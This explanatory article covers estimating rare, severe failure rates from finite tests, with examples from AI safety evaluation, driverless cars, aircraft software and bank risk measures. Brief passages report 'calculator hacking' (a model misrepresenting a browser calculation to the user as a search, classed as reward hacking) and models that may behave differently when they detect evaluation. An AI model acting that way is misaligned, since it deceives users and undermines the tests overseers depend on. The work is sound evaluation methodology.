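# Estimating tail risk from finite samples in systems optimised against a proxy objective

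## Tail risk, proxies and test samples

Tail risk is the part of expected or possible harm that comes from rare, severe outcomes. Engineers have tried to measure it for nuclear reactors, and banks have tried to measure it for their trading books. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now face the same task. They have to estimate the risk from far fewer test cases than the number of times people will use the system. They have also trained and adjusted the system to score well, often on measurements much like the test. Both facts limit what they can infer about tail risk from a good test result.

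Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant answers customers' questions, giving a wrong opening time in 1 of 100 uses and recommending a dangerous dose in 1 of 100,000. The chain tests it on 1,000 uses before launch. It should expect to see about ten wrong opening times, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 20,000. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. After launch, at a million uses a day, the assistant gives about 10,000 wrong opening times and recommends about ten dangerous doses daily. The chain would have needed to test about 69,000 uses to have an even chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose before launch.

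### Failures, their rates and their severity

A failure mode is one distinct way in which a system goes wrong, with its own cause, frequency and severity. A failure rate is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated population of uses, ends in a failure. The pharmacy's assistant has two failure modes, with rates of 0.01 for the opening times and 0.00001 for the doses. Real products have failure rates of this order. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked a behaviour in OpenAI's models that they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the action to the user as a search. GPT-5.4 did this in real traffic at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

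The stated population is an essential part of the definition. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers choose and phrase their prompts and what they count as harm. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) likewise warn readers not to treat their rates as deployment rates, because they generate their prompts artificially from a distribution they can write down.

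Severity is the size of the harm when a failure happens. Suppose a wrong opening time causes 1 unit of harm and a dangerous dose causes 10,000. The expected harm per use is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 from the opening times and 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 from the doses. About 91% of the expected harm comes from a failure mode that the 1,000-use test will miss 99 times in 100. This result depends on the invented units. At 1,000 units per dangerous dose, the two failure modes would contribute equally.

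Multiplying probability by consequence can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance, though Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, considered the two "clearly not the same thing at all". They instead defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. The triplets can be used to draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. If no single use contains both failures, the pharmacy's curve is at 0.01001 for damage of 1 unit or more, drops to 0.00001 for any level above 1 unit and up to 10,000, and is zero beyond that. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them.

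Kaplan and Garrick also responded to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics objected that any list of scenarios is finite, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and giving it a probability like the rest. They noted that there is always one piece of evidence about that category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances there have been for something to happen.

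Eshra and colleagues apply the idea of the risk curve to language models. They score each response for severity, r, choose a threshold τ, and consider the probability p(τ) that r is at least τ. In N independent tests, the expected number of responses at or above the threshold is N × p(τ). For the pharmacy's 1,000 tests, that is about ten cases of at least 1 unit of harm but only 0.01 cases of at least 10,000 units, so the tests would probably include no case that severe.

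### Describing a tail

How quickly a risk curve falls matters as much as where it starts. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as some exponential. If the chance of a loss greater than x is e⁻ˣ, a loss above 10 has a probability of 1 in 22,000 and a loss above 20 a probability of 1 in 485 million. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x², the same two probabilities are 1 in 100 and 1 in 400. A risk manager whose worst loss so far is 10 can nearly ignore the chance of a loss above 20 in the light-tailed case, but not in the heavy-tailed case, where it is only four times as rare as a loss above 10.

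Banks summarise the tail with one of two numbers. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a given small probability, such as 1%, of exceeding. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a given worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Suppose a portfolio loses more than $1 million on 1% of days, and that it loses $2 million on nine in ten of those days and $50 million on the other one in ten. The 1% VaR is $1 million, and the ES over the worst 1% of days is $6.8 million. If the largest loss were $500 million, VaR would still be $1 million, but ES would rise to $51.8 million.

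The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's glossary, *Market risk terminology*, describes VaR as "the worst expected loss" over a given period at a given confidence level. A newcomer could easily misread this as the largest possible loss, but larger losses do happen, and VaR doesn't measure their size. ES takes them into account, but it has to be estimated from the few worst days on record.

### Proxies, optimisation and tests

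A proxy objective is a measurable score that developers optimise a system for in place of the true goal. The pharmacy wants customers to get correct and harmless answers, but checking this is expensive, so it may train the assistant on customers' ratings instead. If the average rating rises from 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5, the assistant has improved on the proxy. The rise doesn't show that its advice on doses has improved, because few customers can tell a wrong dose from a right one.

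Optimisation means any process that raises the proxy score. Training is one example. Another is testing 20 versions of an assistant and keeping the one with the best rating, even if nobody altered any of the 20.

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) find this pattern both in benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and in the reward scores that developers use in training. In each case, selecting or optimising for the score can bring out a mismatch between the score and what it is meant to measure. But a disappointing result after optimisation can have several explanations, and Ulurmak and Kurban want evidence of the particular mechanism before anyone names it as the cause.

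A backtest is an evaluation of a system or strategy on a fixed record of past cases, such as running a trading rule on the last 2,500 days of prices. Bank regulators use the word more narrowly, to mean comparing a bank's daily profits and losses with the VaR figures from its own model. OpenAI's deployment simulation is a backtest in the broad sense. Williams and colleagues took past conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply from each, and had a new model write another.

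Testers who observe no failures can still compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The method is chosen so that the bound falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions of the whole set of tests, such as 5%. At that level, 299 independent tests with no failures give a bound of about 1%. This agrees with Kaur's figure for the number of clean prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at that harm rate.

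### How often, how bad, and how like real use

Discussions of safety testing often conflate frequency, severity and representativeness, which need to be assessed separately. Frequency is how often failures happen, and severity is how much harm each one does. Representativeness is whether the test cases resemble the deployment distribution, the population of situations that arise in real use.

Suppose the assistant gives dangerous doses only when a customer asks about two medicines at once. Such questions make up 1 in 1,000 real uses, and the assistant gets 1 in 100 of them dangerously wrong, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. If the test set has no questions about two medicines, the testers could run a million cases and find no dangerous doses. With a test set of 1,000 questions that are all about two medicines, they would find about ten, but the resulting 1% rate is a thousand times too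 high for ordinary use. To correct it, they need to know how common such questions are among real customers, which they cannot learn from the test.

Developers face this choice in practice. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) rates traditional evaluations, which use deliberately difficult prompts, as better at covering rare, severe risks, and simulated deployment as more representative of the risks in current traffic. The company does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The pharmacy's dangerous dose would be common enough to measure, but only if someone was already looking for it. For kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody has yet identified, Williams and colleagues set a higher detection limit of about 3 in 100,000, and the dangerous dose would fall below it.

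According to Williams and colleagues, sampling from real conversations still leaves two problems: simulating enough cases and recognising a failure among them. Recognising a failure depends on detection sensitivity, the probability that a test or judge flags a failure that did occur. A judge that flags 80% of dangerous doses reduces the pharmacy's chance of noticing one from 1% to 0.8%.

A large and realistic sample can also mislead if test conditions differ from those in real use. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate they later measured was about 21 times as high. They trace most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and much less of it to changes in the mix of conversations between one model's release and the next.

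*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons a test can miss failures that occur in deployment. The deployment queries may differ from the test queries. Even if both come from the same distribution, deployment involves far more queries, so failures too rare to show up in the test can still occur. More representative test queries help only with the first problem.

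### Scarce failures and what optimisation leaves behind

The central difficulty begins with the shortage of test queries. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for deployed models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller example, in which a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. The paper correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but its formula also treats this as the probability of at least one harmful output on a given day, which is about 63%. The two quantities are close only when both are small. A test of 1,000 queries on the same model would find no harmful outputs 999 times in 1,000.

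Optimisation then targets the failures that appear in the sample. Suppose the pharmacy's developers study their ten wrong opening times and fix the fault completely. The failure rate falls a thousandfold, from 0.01001 to 0.00001, but if the dangerous dose again counts as 10,000 units of harm, expected harm falls only from 0.11 to 0.10. The next test of 1,000 uses will almost certainly be clean, just as it would be for an assistant with no faults. The developers did nothing wrong, but they removed the failures that a test of this size could find, so the remaining failures are mostly ones that such a test tends to miss.

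That last inference needs examining because it assumes that the repair did not affect the rare failure. If the developers had made the assistant refer every question about doses to a pharmacist, they would have lowered the rate of the severe failure without ever observing it. Optimisation can reduce unobserved failures in this way. Angell and colleagues study the harm that remains, but they credit advances in alignment (training models to behave as intended) with significantly reducing the likelihood of harmful outputs.

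Optimisation can also introduce new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a training score. But it is a poor example of a hidden failure, because OpenAI says it was frequent enough that an audit of simulated traffic would have found it before release.

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's press release, carried by AAP, states that some failures, such as "hallucinations" (confident false statements), have become less common, but that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and may alter their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves better when tested, its failure rate in the test will be lower than in use, and adding more test cases of the kind it recognises will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

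## What a test with no failures can show

A test with no failures can show how high the failure rate could be while still leaving a fair chance of that result. This is more useful than dividing the number of failures by the number of cases, which gives zero whether the test had ten cases or ten million. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Quigley and Revie objected in 2011 that an estimate of zero is no use to anyone who has to be cautious about a risk.

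### The rule of three

If each use fails with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 tests without a failure, the rule gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.994%. For 3,000, they give 0.1% and 0.0998%. For 3 million, the rule gives one in a million, and the difference is negligible.

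A clean test of 1,000 uses therefore gives the pharmacy an upper bound of 0.3%, which is 300 times the true rate of dangerous doses, 1 in 100,000. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 300,000 clean uses, and an assistant with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing such a test without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, an assistant would need a true rate about 58 times lower than the bound the test was meant to establish.

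The rule is best known in medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators require the rule for side effects that nobody saw in the trials, and notes that, paradoxically, it can suggest a higher frequency than the real one. This happens because the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A drug tested on 100 patients gets an upper limit of 3% for every unseen side effect, including those it never causes.

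The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over repeated audits. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alerts from a detector of AI-written text, and finds that 2,995 clean documents bring the bound below 0.1%. The paper warns that the 95% is not a posterior probability, so the result does not mean that the false-alert rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. The confidence level holds only if the testers fix the number of tests in advance. Testers who decide when to stop by looking at the results need a different method, and so does a developer who publishes the cleanest of several records.

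### When a few failures appear

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.10% with no failures, 0.16% with one, 0.21% with two and 0.35% with five. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 tests if none fail, but about 4,740 if one does.

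The interval also has a lower bound, which is zero when a test has no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which sampling a model's outputs produced no harmful ones. Analysts who report a two-sided 95% interval usually allow a 2.5% error at each end, which raises the upper bound for a test with no failures from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

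Measuring a failure rate takes far more tests than putting a ceiling on it. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the rate observed in n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np). Getting this down to 10% takes about 100/p trials, enough to see about 100 failures. For the dangerous doses, this means 10 million uses, compared with 300,000 uses without a failure to establish the ceiling.

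Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless car would have to drive n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) miles without a death, or about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, so the test for them requires fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles.

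Kalra and Paddock regard 275 million miles as a theoretical minimum, since real cars will have fatal crashes. They calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require the fleet to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars. A margin of 20% at 95% confidence corresponds to a relative standard error of 10.2%, so this requirement nearly matches the 100/p rule.

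### Bounds and evidence

A confidence bound limits one rate. It does not measure how strongly a result favours one account of a system over another, which is what a regulator needs when a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers. For that purpose Kaur uses the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is the riskier one, divided by its probability if the system is the safer one. Multiplying the odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. If the harm rate is pᵤ under the riskier hypothesis and pₛ under the safer one, the ratio for a clean record is

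Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

A value near 1 means the record hardly matters. The next table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 prompts. The safer system always has half the harm rate of the riskier one.

| Harm rate, riskier system | Harm rate, safer system | Ratio after a clean record | Ratio after one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
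| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

At a harm rate of 1%, a clean record turns even odds into about 14 to 1 in favour of the safer system. At 0.001%, it barely changes them. If the test instead produces a single harm, the likelihood ratio in favour of the riskier system approaches 2 as the harm becomes rarer, because that system produces such a harm twice as often. This ratio hardly depends on the length of the test.

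Kaur also calculates the riskier rate, pᵤ, at which a clean record and a single harm carry equal weight as evidence. On a logarithmic scale, a clean record has a weight of about n × pᵤ × (1 − r), where r is the safer rate divided by the riskier one, and one harm has a weight of ln(1/r) minus that amount. The two are equal when pᵤ = ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. One harm carries more weight below that rate, but Kaur finds that a clean record carries more above it, by a factor of 1.4 on the same scale when the rate is 1%.

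The comparison at 1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single harm would also be evidence for the safer system (a ratio of 0.15). At that rate, the riskier system should produce about five harms in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three. A clean record and a single harm favour different systems only when the riskier system's harm rate is below 0.267%, which is twice the crossing rate. The comparison also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If the claim is that a model cannot produce some output at all, one reproduced example is nearly decisive evidence against it, and Kaur accepts that a clean record of any length barely supports it.

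### Are safety benchmarks worthless?

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight public suites of safety tests. The audit used only each suite's prompt count and assumed harm rates, so it describes what a result with no harms would show, not how any model performed. Such a result on AdvBench, which has 520 adversarial prompts, would put an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one in 174. On the largest suite, which has 2,100 cases, the bound would be 0.14%, or one in 701. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still produce no harms 59% of the time on the 520 prompts and 12% of the time on the 2,100 cases.

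Comparing two models is harder. If their harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time, depending on the suite. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The 2,100 cases are multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench, and the 250 prompts are from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The same formula is applied to both suites, but a result with no failures on either would not show how many harmful answers a model avoided.

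Kaur presents the audit as a defence of benchmarks. Recent critics have questioned whether attack success rates are comparable between systems, whether good results hold when the prompts are reworded and whether the tests are precise enough. Kaur accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion some people draw from them, that safety benchmarks are "close to worthless".

Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides specify a harm rate. A clean run of 520 prompts counts against any harm rate above 0.57%. At the pharmacy chain's million uses a day, that rate would mean 5,700 harmful answers daily, so the result is useful to the chain before it launches an assistant. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, the same run changes the odds by only about 0.3%, and Kaur agrees that current suites are several orders of magnitude too small to test for harms that rare. Kaur estimates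 that, with a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean record can shift the odds by a factor of two only if the harm rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000, and recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for rarer harms. Kaur's defence is convincing for common harms, provided that the formula's assumptions about the prompt count hold.

### Tests that resemble one another

Test writers often produce hundreds of prompts by rewording a few dozen. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others too, so the extra versions add little information. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

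Suppose a suite has 3,000 prompts in 300 families of ten. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 1,579 and the bound for a clean record rises from 0.10% to 0.19%. If the prompts are near-duplicates and ρ is 0.9, the effective sample size is 330 and the bound is 0.91%. Kaur calls this correction a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. That model gives bounds of about 0.14% and 0.77% for these two cases, so the heuristic is conservative in both. Both methods need a value for ρ, which testers can't estimate from a clean record because it contains no failures. They have to assume a value or use one from a model that did fail.

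The choice of what to count sometimes matters more than any correction. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) checked how often their fault detector would wrongly flag a healthy component of a simulated decision-making system. The full experiment ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but they treated components, not episodes, as the independent units. They found no false flags among 20 components and reported a bound of 13.9% on the false-flag rate. Counting each component separately under each level of demand gave 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%.

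Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

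A test with fewer trials can still provide as much evidence. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes, each building on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. A single unsuccessful campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of one ninth for the model being unsafe rather than safe. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if the harm rate is 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one. However, testers can only learn the 90% figure by trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a figure.

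When test results are correlated, an assessor should sometimes have less confidence after seeing no failures than after seeing a few, as Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. For example, a car whose mistakes come in bursts, such as during sudden changes in weather, can drive a long way without making any. A few isolated failures would be evidence against such bursts, while a clean record leaves the possibility open. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence does no harm, so the assumption needs to be checked case by case.

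### A system that changes

A test with no failures is evidence only about the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim be run on the same version of the software that the claim covers. Developers usually repair a failure when they find one, which creates a new version that needs its own tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse without limit. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Their data from a command and control system show how progress slows. After the 40th failure and repair, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70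 times. They explain that debugging removes the frequent failures first. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

### Judges that miss failures or invent them

The formulas also assume that the judge recognises every failure. If it detects a share s of failures (its sensitivity), it flags failures in a share s × p of all uses. A clean record of n tests bounds s × p at 3/n, so the bound on the failure rate p is 3/(s × n). With 3,000 clean tests, a sensitivity of 80% raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.125%, and a sensitivity of 50% raises it to 0.2%.

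The sensitivity is also uncertain. If the pharmacy tests its judge on 50 answers known to be dangerous and the judge flags 40, the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is about 68%. Using that figure gives a bound of 0.15%, and because either bound may be wrong, the combined claim can fail up to 10% of the time. The 50 answers must also resemble the failures that matter. A judge that detects overdoses of one medicine may miss every dangerous combination of two, in which case no number of clean tests can limit the estimated rate of those combinations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a medical study reports that "no serious adverse effects were seen", readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

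False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of good answers, it flags s × p + f × (1 − p) of all answers. Suppose f is 0.1% and s is 80%. In 300,000 uses, the pharmacy should expect about three dangerous doses. The judge would flag two or three of them, along with about 300 harmless answers. Chance alone moves the number of false alarms up or down by about 17, so the total number of flags can't reveal two or three real failures. If the testers treat every flag as a failure, their bound cannot settle below f/s, or 0.125%, however many tests they run. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if they know f very precisely. Having pharmacists read the 300 or so flagged answers would work better.

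In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubt has therefore moved to whether the test equipment and the procedure for deciding which outputs are correct can be completely trusted.

### What prior knowledge adds

No realistic amount of testing can show that some systems are as reliable as they need to be. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such software would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114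 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a repaired program from the history of its earlier failures. They fitted one to data on six programs. It predicted that the first program would reach the target only after 23 bugs were removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. They did find that the expected test time is only 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second. They don't consider this exception much help, because flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second and slower systems usually take longer to process each one.

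Bayesian statistics can bring in other evidence through a prior, which is a probability distribution the assessor gives the failure rate before the test. The results then update it. Suppose the pharmacy chain considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, so the 95% bound is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as before. This time the chain can say that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability, but only if it accepts the prior.

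Other priors give different bounds. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that gives more weight to rates near zero, gives a bound of about 1.9/n, which is 0.19% for 1,000 clean tests instead of 0.3%. If the chain's prior is as favourable as one based on 10,000 earlier clean uses, another 1,000 clean tests give a bound of 3/11,000, or 0.027%, but ten elevenths of the support for that bound comes from the prior.

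Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that, with a prior meant to express ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing. They then asked what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one example, the assessor had to put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

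A full prior also commits an assessor to opinions about every possible failure rate, which few people have. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the developers met their target, and the method finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's cars. Let ε be the developers' target rate, θ the prior confidence that they met it and p the rate to rule out. In the worst case, the car either has the rate ε, with probability θ, or a rate barely worse than p. For small rates, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

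n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set the target at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident before the test that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of about 49%.

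An assessor can also use the method to apply evidence from one version of a car to the next. If the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car meets the target.

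An assessment that is conservative about one quantity can be overoptimistic about another. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior which is the worst case for the average failure rate can give overoptimistic answers about whether the rate is below a limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports a similar problem with records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. Assessors who tried to use such records cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

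The main objection to all these methods is that their conclusions depend mostly on the prior. In the formula above, an assessor with a prior confidence of 95% needs no test miles. Zhao and colleagues would answer that their method at least makes the assumption explicit and adds nothing to it. They suggest that the 90% could come from verifying a simple safety system that can stop the car and is separate from its machine learning. That is reasonable if such a system exists and can prevent most fatal crashes, but someone still has to justify the number. Littlewood and Strigini considered one common justification, the past success of a development method. Starting from ignorance, they calculate that after n successes in n projects the probability of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 92%, enough to support the 90% prior, but few developers have ten earlier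 systems that are similar enough and have run for long enough to count as successes.

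## Why a finite backtest understates rare large losses

A failure rate counts a $10 loss and a $10 million loss equally. Anyone deciding whether to run a trading strategy needs its average result, which weights each loss by its size. That average is much harder to estimate than a failure rate when most of it depends on a few very large losses.

### A losing strategy that looks profitable

Suppose each use of a strategy loses 20,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise gains 1. The strategy's true mean is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000, or about −1 per use. A backtest of 1,000 independent uses can give the following results.

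| Large losses in the backtest | Probability | Average result per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | +1 |
| 1 | 9.05% | −19 |
| 2 | 0.45% | −39 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | −59 or worse |

The probability-weighted average of these results is −1, which is the true mean, so the sample mean is right on average. But nine in ten backtests of this length give +1, which is 2 too high, and the rest are too low by at least 18. An analyst who runs only one backtest will probably see a steady profit.

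Lengthening a backtest reduces this understatement only slowly. With 10,000 uses, 37% of backtests still contain no loss and show a mean of +1. The strategy would break even if the probability of a loss were 1 in 20,001, so by the rule of three it takes about 60,000 uses without a loss to show with 95% confidence that a strategy of this kind makes money. That conclusion also requires knowing that no loss can exceed 20,000. After 1,000 uses without a loss, the upper confidence bound on the loss rate is 0.3%, which allows a true mean as low as −59. If the loss could be of any size, a record without losses would set no lower limit on the mean.

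Analysts usually judge the reliability of a mean by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √n. The strategy's true standard deviation is 200, so the true standard error for 1,000 uses is 6.3. In a backtest with no large losses, however, every result is +1, so the calculated standard error is zero. If the ordinary gains varied with a standard deviation of 1, it would be about 0.03, and the average profit would appear more than 30 standard errors above zero.

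A backtest that misses the rare loss overstates the mean and understates the variance, so the sample variance does not reveal the error. For independent observations, the covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance is μ₃/n, where μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the true mean. Rare large losses make μ₃ negative, so higher sample means tend to come with lower sample variances. A backtest with one loss has a mean of −19, but the loss also raises the calculated standard error to 20, so a conventional test would not rule out that the strategy is profitable.

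### Estimating VaR and ES from past losses

Banks often estimate tail losses by historical simulation, which uses past results without assuming a formula for their distribution. To estimate the 1% VaR from 1,000 days, an analyst sorts the daily losses and takes roughly the tenth largest. The 1% ES is the average of the ten largest. When the tail does not contain a whole number of days, the next loss gets a fractional weight. For the 2.5% ES over 250 days, the tail contains 6.25 days, so the analyst adds the six worst losses to a quarter of the seventh and divides by 6.25.

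Historical simulation cannot produce an estimate larger than the largest loss in the data. A record of 250 days has a 78% chance of containing no loss as large as the true one-day-in-1,000 loss. At that probability, or at one in a million, historical simulation returns the worst day on record. Estimating a larger loss requires assuming a shape for the tail, for example by fitting a tail model.

The historical ES also tends to be too low on average. In *Historical Simulation Systematically Underestimates the Expected Shortfall*, García-Risueño (2025) fitted distributions to the returns of two bonds and two stocks, then drew half a million artificial datasets for each sample size. The average 2.5% ES rose steadily with sample size before levelling off. For one bond, it was still far from its final value with fewer than 100 returns. The mean return in the same datasets showed no such trend.

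The direction of this bias follows from a formula. If a is the tail probability and L the loss, the true ES is the minimum, over all values of c, of

c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/a.

Historical simulation replaces the expectation E with the sample average and, in effect, picks the c that minimises the result for that sample. This minimum can't be higher than the result of using the population's optimal c in the same sample, which on average equals the true ES. So the historical ES, calculated with fractional weights, is on average either exact or too low.

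The bias can be small. For losses from a Pareto distribution (a standard heavy-tailed model) whose tail falls as x^−2.5, the 1% ES estimated from 300 days averages about 96% of its true value. The spread of the estimates matters more. In the strategy above, the true 1% ES is about 199, but a backtest with no losses gives −1 (a gain of 1) and a backtest with one loss gives 1,999. Nine in ten estimates would lead a risk manager to set aside nothing, even though their average is close to the true value.

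### How precise are the estimates?

Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, measured the spread by simulation. They drew 20 million samples of each size from a Student-t distribution, estimated VaR and ES by historical simulation, and divided each estimate by the true value, so a perfect estimate would give a ratio of 1. The probability of a loss above x falls roughly as x^−α, where α is the tail index, so a lower α means a heavier tail. The table gives the range that contained the middle 99% of the ratios for VaR and ES at the 1% level.

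| Sample | VaR, α = 2.5 | ES, α = 2.5 | VaR, α = 5 | ES, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.61–2.46 | 0.42–3.42 | 0.72–1.70 | 0.61–1.82 |
| 4 years | 0.74–1.51 | 0.59–2.27 | 0.82–1.29 | 0.75–1.40 |
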